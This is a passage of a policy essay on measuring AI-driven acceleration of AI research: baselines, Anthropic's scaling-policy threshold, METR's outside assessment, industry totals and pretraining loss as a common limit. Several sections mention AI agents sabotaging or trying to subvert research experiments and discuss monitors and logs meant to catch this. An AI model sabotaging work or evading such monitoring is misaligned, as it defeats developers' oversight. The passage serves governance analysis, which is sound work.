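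Computing power is another weak point. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a firm whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. In Redwood Research's model, doubling progress takes a labour speed-up of 5.3, but only 2.5 if computing power for experiments grows by the same factor as labour. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than its accounts would be, but METR's evidence doesn't clearly rule it out. According to Lorica, METR is confident that growth in *training* compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but experiments are a separate use of compute.

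Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their speed-up at about 12. These reports are weak support because staff may overestimate. When they reported a median of 4 in the spring, Redwood Research's low-confidence best guess at the actual speed-up was about 1.55. If staff still overestimate by the same factor, a reported 12 corresponds to an actual speed-up of between 4 and 5.

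Algorithmic progress is also an unstable unit, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which one design change makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If two developers adopted this change and tested it, one at each scale, they would report very different progress.

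Labour speed-up needs a definition too. Redwood Research separates four things that people mean by it:

- how many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the firm to be equally productive
- how many times more staff the firm would need, without AI, to be equally productive
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
- what fraction of the work AI does

Having ten times the staff helps much less than having staff who work ten times as fast, because people have to coordinate and many tasks can't be split. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog adds that the last two definitions don't account for how AI changes which work a firm does. A standard that required every developer to report its "productivity uplift" would therefore need to specify which definition to use.

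### Adding up an industry

Computing power, spending and incidents can be added across firms if the firms use shared definitions. Spending, for example, can be totalled even if the same amount speeds up research more at one developer than at another. Chan and colleagues point out that firms with different workflows may categorise their use of computing power differently. When a developer rents chips from a rival's cloud business, the two also need a rule for which of them counts those chips. Incidents are harder to total because it can be unclear whether an AI agent sabotaged an experiment or just misread its instructions. The total may also rise only because one firm installed a better monitor.

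Averaging firms' percentages usually doesn't give the percentage for the whole industry. Suppose firm A spends $8 billion of its $10 billion research budget on computing power, and firm B spends $1 billion of its $2 billion budget. Their shares are 80% and 50%, which average 65%. But together they spend $9 billion of $12 billion, or 75%. A government that wants the industry's share has to collect the dollar amounts, not just the percentages.

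Adding speed-up ratios gives a meaningless total. If A's acceleration is 2.0 and B's is 1.0, the industry's acceleration is not 3.0. The government could combine the ratios in other ways, but it would have to choose one. If A has 70% of the industry's research computing power and the government weights by that, the industry figure is 1.7. It is 1.5 if each firm counts equally, and 2.0 if the government takes the highest figure.

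The weighted average suits someone who wants to know how much the industry's research has sped up overall, and the equal average suits someone who wants to know how widely automation has spread. Someone worried about losing control of one firm's research needs the highest figure, which an average can hide. If four more firms joined at 1.0, the equal average would fall to about 1.2 even though A hadn't slowed down. However, the firm with the highest acceleration isn't necessarily the most advanced. If A is behind and catching up, B's progress still determines how fast the frontier advances.

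Changes in the weights can also create a trend. If B buys enough chips to bring A's share down from 70% to 50%, the weighted average falls from 1.7 to 1.5, even though neither firm has slowed down and the industry has more computing power than before. A government would have to publish the weights along with the average, or keep them fixed for a few years at a time.

An industry-wide assessment can also combine judgements about individual companies. METR (2025) announced a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company and to merge the results into public assessments of the whole industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Assessors can accept different evidence from each firm and allow for differences between firms, so they have less need of common metrics. But outsiders can't recalculate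 a judgement, and a change from one year to the next may come from the assessors rather than from a change in risk.

### Confidential totals over a handful of firms

Chan and colleagues, most of them then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, propose that governments build systems for confidential reporting, "potentially in the form of industry-wide aggregates". They name four promising candidates for such reporting: how far firms use AI in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems try to subvert the research, how firms distribute their computing power, and what share of research spending goes on computing power.

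Firms would be reluctant to publish most of these. Chan and colleagues rate the data on decisions and computing power as highly sensitive, the data on incidents as moderately to highly sensitive, and the spending share as moderately sensitive. Figures on computing power, for example, would show rivals how much a firm has and how productively it uses it. Publishing only an industry total seems to avoid this problem. If a government collects the figures, firms also don't have to exchange them directly, which antitrust law may restrict.

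Only some of the four candidates make good industry totals. Computing power and incidents can be added across firms if they are defined the same way, and so can spending if firms report it in dollars rather than only as a share. The data on decisions would come from a survey, in which staff might rate how crucial AI was to a decision to start a training run. Adding these ratings would not give a useful total, and a 4 at one firm may not mean the same as a 4 at another. But the survey could also ask whether the firm adopted an AI's recommendation without significant changes. A government could count those decisions across firms once it had settled which decisions are high-stakes. To make survey answers more comparable, Chan and colleagues suggest that firms hire outside organisations to collect them with standard methods.

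The larger problem is the small number of firms. If only two report, each can subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's exactly. A third firm gives only limited protection. If the total is 100 units of computing power and firm A has 45, A knows that B and C have 55 between them. If a public estimate puts B at around 35, A can infer that C has around 20. Such estimates are likely to exist, since Chan and colleagues recommend that outside groups make them from public sources.

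Some totals reveal individual firms' figures without any subtraction. A total of zero incidents means that every firm reported zero. If one developer has most of the computing power, the total is a fair estimate of that developer's own amount. When a new firm joins the scheme, subtracting the previous quarter's total from the current one may give roughly that firm's figure. Publishing an unweighted average instead offers no protection, because anyone who knows the number of firms can multiply to recover the total.

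In other industries, statistical offices withhold a total when few firms contribute to it or one firm dominates it, because the total could reveal a firm's own figures. Applying that rule strictly to frontier AI might leave nothing to publish. A government could instead publish totals in broad bands or delay them by a year, but either would make it harder for the public to see a sudden jump. It makes more sense for the government to receive each firm's figures in confidence and treat the published total as a by-product. Officials could then see which firm was behind a jump, which they couldn't tell from the total alone.

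### What each use requires

In the table below, the industry aggregate has two rows because totals and averages have different requirements.

| Use | Calculation | What has to be the same | What can differ between firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger on one firm's own trend | The firm's figure now, divided by its figure in the baseline period | The firm's method over time, so that *k* and *g* stay constant; a rough idea of *g* to set the level | The metric, *k*, *g* and the baseline |
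| Uniform threshold | Each firm's figure against one limit | The kind of acceleration, *k* and *g*; also the baseline speed, if the limit is meant to cap speed | Internal organisation, if the metric allows for it |
| Watching a race | One firm's level and speed against another's | A unit such as points on one index, measured at the same date; multiples are not enough | Each firm's baseline |
| Industry total (computing power, spending, incidents) | Sum | Units, definitions and period, with a rule against double counting | How fast each firm is accelerating |
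| Industry average of acceleration | Weighted average, or the highest figure | The kind of acceleration, *k* and *g*, with published weights | The size of each firm, which the weights can reflect |

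## Triggers tied to a developer's own baseline

To set a trigger based on its own trend, a developer first declares a baseline, such as the number of points its models gained per year on a capability index between two dates. It keeps measuring the same thing in the same way, and at set intervals it divides the current rate by the baseline rate. The developer announces in advance a threshold for this ratio and what it will do when the ratio reaches it, such as invite an outside review. With a baseline of 10 points a year and a threshold of 2, the developer must act once its models gain 20 points in a year, regardless of what is happening at other firms.

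These triggers don't require data from other developers. But someone has to choose the baseline, the measure, the multiple of the baseline that activates the trigger, and the duty that follows, and so far developers have chosen these themselves.

### Anthropic's threshold

The most detailed trigger of this kind is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, which took effect in July. Anthropic can cross its threshold for automated research in two ways. One is if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This tests what the models can do, so it needs no baseline.

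The other is "dramatic acceleration". It requires that Anthropic see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

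The policy defines doubling as two years of baseline progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these make training 9 times as effective after one year and 81 times as effective after two. A firm has therefore doubled its pace when it achieves the 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still only triples in that year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient.

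The two comparisons guard against different errors. Suppose a firm's models normally gain 10 points a year, and it then buys enough computing power for them to gain 20 without any help from AI. A pace of 20 points is double the historical rate but no faster than expected without AI, so the trigger stays off. Now suppose good ideas run short and the pace would have dropped to 5 points, but AI keeps it at 10. That is double what the firm would have managed without AI but no faster than before, so the trigger again stays off.

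Anthropic settled this second case in its July revision, reasoning that the trend might continue if a slowdown from other causes kept cancelling out AI's contribution. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement. But half of such a firm's progress would come from AI, and its staff could be becoming less able to oversee the research even though the pace looked normal. A government worried about oversight would need a second trigger, perhaps based on the share of work that AI leads.

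### What follows when Anthropic crosses it

Crossing the threshold most clearly affects the review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. If a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and redactions prevent outsiders from judging its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly unredacted version and publish a commentary. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve it.

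The policy also lists safety measures for this stage, including ambitious security research and central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. Anthropic said in April that it had already launched the security projects, which do not depend on reaching the threshold.

Delaying development is a much greater sacrifice, and Anthropic's promises to do so depend on its competitors. It will delay as needed if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if all the competitors at this level can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, until its own precautions match theirs. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions hold. It could therefore learn from its own data that its pace has doubled, but still need other companies'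 data to tell whether its promise to delay applies.

Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the old trigger, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. An executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the new version, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that the old text had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

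### How the three companies' thresholds compare

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards even during development. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

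For self-improvement, a model reaches the High threshold when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, relative to 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which has since been revised, had a level for models that leave AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It gave no multiple for the acceleration and no dates for the historical rates. A second level covered models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. This second level is easier to reach than Anthropic's equivalent because it covers one team rather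 than a whole research staff, but harder because Anthropic allows the AI to cost up to five times as much.

| Threshold | What has to speed up | Baseline | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | AI capabilities overall | The rate expected without AI's help, and the fastest extended rate seen without it | 2 times |
| OpenAI, High | The work of OpenAI's researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | As much as from a very good engineer as assistant |
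| OpenAI, Critical | Generational improvements in models | Equivalent progress in 2024 | 5 times, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | AI progress | "Historical rates" | "Substantially" |

Suppose a firm's models gained 10 points in 2024, and their best extended stretch before AI helped was 14 points a year. The models now gain 30 points a year, mostly because of AI. Anthropic's historical comparison would measure this against the 14-point baseline and get 2.1 times, which is over its limit. OpenAI's would measure it against the 10 points gained in 2024 and get 3 times, but the firm wouldn't reach Critical until its models gained 50 points a year. So if Anthropic announces that it has crossed its threshold and OpenAI doesn't, nobody can infer from this that Anthropic is moving faster.

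OpenAI's Critical duties would begin much later than Anthropic's, but each firm would still notice its own acceleration. This difference is tolerable if a government only wants a sudden change at any firm to prompt some response.

The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework does not define which safeguards would meet the Critical standard or give a criterion for a superhuman research scientist. It also notes that self-improvement was the only risk category without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5. Three outside organisations evaluated the model's cyber capabilities.

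### How METR tested the threshold at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough outside test of such a trigger so far. Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people according to Bot Mutiny, worked from 12 August to 29 October.

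METR's data included scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, even though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated unreleased models by the date most Anthropic employees could start using them, which put them on the same timeline as released ones. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier baseline period, or roughly two years of progress in one.

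Anthropic's unreleased models strengthened the evidence for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that, from public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the underlying rate had not changed. A single jump and a lasting acceleration can look the same at first. If models normally gain 10 points a year, a one-time jump of 10 more brings that year's gain to 20, and the pace seems to have doubled, but the next year's gain is 10 again. Further models that stay on the steeper line make a lasting acceleration more likely, and some of those models were visible only inside Anthropic.

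METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 estimate. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also gives a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, based on varying the assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed.

Whether progress appears to speed up can depend on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. In an invented example, one model solves 50% of the tasks in a test, its successor 75% and the next model 90%. If task difficulty follows a logistic curve, with most tasks near the middle and few at the extremes, the two steps are equal gains in capability, so progress is steady. If it follows a Cauchy curve, which has many more extreme tasks, the second step is about 2.1 times as large as the first, so the pace of progress has roughly doubled. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fitted its data about equally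 well, so the data can't determine which one a trigger should use.

METR therefore didn't rely on the index alone. Most of the team judged from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. A trigger with legal consequences that relied on this kind of expert judgement would need to specify whose judgement counts.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

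To apply Anthropic's threshold, an assessor also has to work out why the pace has changed. METR tentatively put AI's share of the change at 80% for October 2026, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Interviewees gave different explanations for the speed-up. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

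The 80% figure also affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. The actual pace would then be double the historical rate but only 1.67 times the rate expected without AI. Read strictly, the policy requires the pace to be at least double both rates. If AI still supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the historical rate to meet that requirement.

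Cotra paraphrases the policy's threshold as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and she concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. Her reading is natural, because the policy also requires that AI *plausibly* caused a substantial part of the doubling. That requirement would add little if Anthropic already had to show that AI alone had doubled the pace. But a firm that applied this stricter reading could wait some time before declaring that it had crossed the threshold, without breaking its commitment.

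It is hard to identify what caused a speedup, even when a firm has no reason to slant its explanation. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models, on top of a one-off jump in performance. A firm whose baseline entirely predated reasoning models could have seen its pace double because of one new technique that people invented.

### What other firms' models revealed

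The figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models because this kind of index estimates how hard each test is from the results of the models that took it. Adding models changes those estimates, which changes the distances between Anthropic's own models.

One of METR's two explanations is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. A small underestimate at the end of the baseline period can greatly inflate the measured acceleration, because it lowers the baseline rate and raises the recent one. Suppose a firm's best model scored 100 in March 2024, 116 in October 2025 and 135 in October 2026. It gained about 10 points a year in the first period and 19 in the second, an acceleration by a factor of 1.9. If the middle score should have been 118.5, the gains become 11.7 and 16.5 points a year, and the factor falls to 1.4.

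If Anthropic instead tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, the rivals' scores overstate their models' abilities and distort estimates of how hard the tests are. In that case, the 1.9 figure is still valid.

An assessor with only Anthropic's models would have seen no sign of either problem. Once Anthropic has settled on an index, it can track its own trend without other firms' data, but it may need their models to check that the index is sound. Those firms wouldn't have to report anything, because METR could use scores from models that outsiders can already test. This asks far less of them than a common reporting standard would.

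### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, Anthropic published a Risk Report on its models as of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI ("not yet by a factor of 2").

METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that a leading indicator in this version implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought the public would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

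In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning.

Anthropic's public sentence was accurate as a best guess, but a reader could reasonably have pictured an acceleration of 1.4, with plenty of time to prepare. A gap of 0.03 is meaningless when the uncertainty runs to several tenths, yet it matters greatly under the trigger because a duty applies only once the threshold is crossed. Since Anthropic judged that it had not crossed, its policy did not require an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted at the time that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one and hadn't. METR reviewed this part of the report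 anyway, because Anthropic had already given it access for the wider assessment.

A developer could avoid much of this by publishing the estimate and its range alongside the verdict. It could also attach lighter duties to earlier thresholds, such as an outside review at 1.5 and tighter security at 2. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding requirements.

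### The case for using each firm's own baseline

A firm's safety work is adapted to its past pace of development. Suppose a firm releases a new generation of models every six months and its safety team needs twelve weeks to test each one. If the pace doubles, testing takes up nearly all of the three months between releases. The team has this problem whether the firm leads the industry or trails it, and neither a rival's figures nor a shared metric would help anyone notice it sooner.

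A trigger tied to a developer's own baseline can also use the best evidence each firm has. Anthropic's evidence included unreleased models and internal training data, which no common standard yet requires. METR took eleven weeks to assess Anthropic on the company's own measures, and afterward both Anthropic and everyone else understood Anthropic's situation much better. Negotiating an industry-wide measure first would have taken longer.

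### The developer's room to choose

A developer that can choose its own baseline can also shape the result. Suppose a firm's models gained 14 index points in 2023, 8 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. The 2026 gain is 2.5 times the 2024 gain, about 1.8 times the average of the three earlier years, and about 1.4 times the 2023 gain. The firm will prefer 2023 as its baseline if it wants to avoid a duty, or 2024 if it wants to impress investors.

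A baseline that moves forward each year is even worse. If a firm's pace grows by half every year, from 10 points to 15, 22.5 and then about 34, it more than triples in three years but never reaches twice the previous year's pace.

Anthropic's rule to use the fastest extended rate prevents the company from picking a slow year to exaggerate its acceleration. But the company still decides what counts as a generation and when AI's contributions became significant. The later it puts that date, the more AI-assisted progress enters the baseline and the harder the threshold is to reach. METR's baseline may have made the acceleration look smaller because it ran to October 2025, when coding agents were already in use, though a relatively slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may have had the opposite effect.

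Anthropic has also changed the wording of its threshold. In February its policy set the threshold at compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. In July it revised the threshold again to deal with AI that merely offsets a slowdown, and by then the wording no longer mentioned 2018 to 2024. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and each revision had a sensible reason. But even a well-meaning firm hasn't really committed itself in advance if it rewords its threshold twice in under five months.

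The choice of measure matters just as much. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic's index may lean heavily towards agentic coding tasks. If a firm's models start improving three times as fast at coding and no faster at anything else, an index with half its weight on coding will show an acceleration of 2, and one with a quarter will show 1.5.

Finally, the developer decides when to declare. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that in early November, Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 9 November its report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said that the model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected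 from future models.

Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy does say "observe or expect", and an early warning should look ahead. But outsiders can't check an expectation until the future models exist, and a less candid firm could have claimed to expect less. The policy also requires outside review of reports on models that have crossed the threshold, but Anthropic has now crossed it without saying that any current model has. Whether its next Risk Report needs an outside reviewer therefore depends on how the company reads its own policy.

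Anthropic did declare that it had crossed the threshold, though, days after letting METR publish an estimate near the limit. This is some evidence that a developer can apply its own trigger honestly, but it would be stronger if declaring had placed a heavier burden on the company. Under the old rule, crossing the threshold could have halted training while competitors carried on, and the company would have been far more tempted to settle on 1.97. A self-measured trigger is therefore safest when it leads to something a firm can accept, such as an outside review or a fuller report. Governments should be less willing to let a firm do its own measuring as the resulting duty becomes more burdensome.

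### What an outside assessor can repair

An assessor can catch mistakes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. The survey was also small, with coarse answer options, and the argument overlooked the danger that AI might greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

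An assessor can also expose a misleading summary, as METR did with "not yet by a factor of 2". Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. Readers therefore know that the most informative evidence is missing.

METR could not require Anthropic to share any evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Few people can judge this kind of evidence, and the firms they assess want to hire them. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and turned it down, and that a colleague without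 this conflict had reviewed that person's contribution.

A government inspector with legal powers would not need an invitation. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A subpoena would solve the access problem, but the evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

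An inspector also can't make up for a measure that stops working. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the models already solve most of the tasks. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Once a firm's models have solved nearly everything in its index, the firm has to switch to harder tests, and it can keep its declared baseline only if it runs the old models on those tests too.

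## One limit for every developer

A trigger that each firm writes for itself is only as strict as the firm wants it to be, so one rule for everybody has an obvious appeal. That phrase can describe at least three different rules:

- **The same level.** No developer may train a model that passes a fixed point, such as a score on a capability index, a value of pretraining loss or an amount of computing power.
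- **The same multiple.** No developer's research may run at more than, say, twice its own declared baseline.
- **The same procedure.** Every developer takes the same steps, such as declaring a baseline and admitting outside evaluators, but no figure sets a limit.

Only a limit set at a common level requires fully comparable figures. If one firm's index reads five points too high, that firm has to stop five points before its rivals. Under a common multiple, a constant error like this does no harm, but the firms still have to measure the same kind of acceleration. A common procedure requires only agreement on what counts as completing each step.

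### A fast firm and a slow one

Limiting every firm to the same multiple of its own baseline pace can widen a fast firm's lead, although the rule sounds fair because every firm gets the same number. Suppose a fast firm's best model scores 180 on a shared index, and its models gained 20 points in the baseline year. A slow firm's best model scores 160, after a gain of 10. If neither may exceed twice its baseline pace, the fast firm may gain 40 points next year and the slow firm 20. If both use their full allowance, they finish at 220 and 180, and the gap between them doubles from 20 points to 40. The slow firm would break the rule by gaining 25 points, even though it would still be 35 points behind.

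Latecomers would suffer most, since they can often speed up a great deal by copying what the leaders have worked out. A firm that expected the rule would also have good reason to rush during the baseline period, because any gain it made then would permanently raise its allowance.

A common level of 200 has the opposite effect. At their baseline paces, the fast firm reaches it in one year and then waits three more for the slow firm to catch up. The rule treats equally capable models alike, which is what matters to a government that fears the capability itself, though the fast firm's investors would call the wait unfair.

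A multiple of each firm's earlier pace makes more sense for a government worried about weak oversight, because doubling the pace strains a fast firm's safety team about as much as a slow one's. The multiple works as a trigger for outside review but not as a ceiling, because it would allow the largest increase to the firm already closest to danger.

According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that labs wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. This rule is almost purely procedural, because every firm counts days the same way and only "frontier" needs a common definition. Each firm can decide for itself when the wait applies if "frontier-advancing" means better than its own previous models, but if it means better than anyone's, the rule requires a ranking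 of every firm's models, including unreleased ones.

### OpenAI's "common limits"

The fullest proposal for a common level comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards and argued that developers should use this measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage.

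The essay proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until the ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. The essay's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the full passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want labs to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

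Pachocki gave no number for the first limit, and Davidmanheim notes that several people at OpenAI quickly said they weren't making a specific proposal. Who has to reach the milestone is also unclear. The essay refers to "our ability" to monitor AI, so one lab's breakthrough might lift the limit for every lab. Kaplan, summarising the idea for Anthropic, describes labs using the measure individually, which suggests each might have to qualify separately. In that case, the labs would need a common test of monitoring as well as a common measure of loss.

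### How pretraining loss works

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a huge body of text. To measure its loss, a tester runs it on text it hasn't seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

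loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the negative natural logarithms would be about 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss, which is their average, would be 0.80. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or about 2.2, which is why researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". A perplexity of 2.2 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

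OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. At these losses, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a 37% chance and the mathematics model 47%, while a model in Pachocki's range would give it about 50%. These differences look small, and nobody could have predicted from them which abilities would appear at which loss.

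OpenAI isn't far from that window. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' loss curves, puts the loss at 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for OpenAI's unreleased November model. Another drop of the same size would bring it to 0.703.

### Why loss is attractive as a common measure

Loss summarises a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as ordinary benchmarks. That is useful now that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues found. A falling loss may also signal abilities that nobody has thought to test. A lab can measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If that stage is itself risky, the lab can stop before starting it.

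Pachocki adds that loss could serve as a shared benchmark regardless of how automated development is. A regulator could then apply the same loss limit to different developers without working out how much of each one's progress came from AI, which was the most contested part of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

This is also why a loss limit can't replace a limit on research acceleration. Two firms could both reach a loss of 0.70 in the same month, one after four years of human work and the other after four months of nearly autonomous research. The second firm's staff would have had far less time to understand what their agents were doing.

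### What has to match

Anthropic published its own curve in December. According to 机器之心, it runs from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own data and units, and Faisal reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Comparing the figures directly would make Claude 1 appear far better at predicting text than GPT-6.2 Astra.

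To compare their loss values, the labs would first have to use the same text, because some text is more predictable. OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase, which its rivals don't have. The text must also be new to every model, because a model that has trained on a passage will predict it unusually well. An outside body could hold a secret test text and run each lab's models on it. It would have to replace the text from time to time and retest the older models.

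The labs also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two firms' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one firm divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. If firms had to stop when loss per token fell below 0.70, only the second would have to stop. Dividing both totals by the number of characters instead is a simple remedy.

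A change of tokenizer may distort even OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the curve may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from the same text, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. The apparently flat stretch after GPT-4 would then hide a fair amount of progress. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's overall shape is an artefact, though OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on.

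Finally, the models have to produce comparable probabilities. Most language models assign a probability to each token given the tokens before it. A text diffusion model, which refines a whole passage over several steps, has no directly equivalent probability, and testers can usually calculate only a bound on one. A standard written for next-token models would need a separate rule for diffusion models.

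Most of this is solvable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, which ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov used text newer than any of the models and corrected for differences in how they split text into tokens. Results on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mix correlated strongly, which eases the worry that a test on code favours models trained heavily on code. Results on individual datasets correlated less strongly, so a regulator would need to test on a mixture of datasets. It would also need access to the closed labs' base models, which Ivanov didn't have.

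### What loss leaves out

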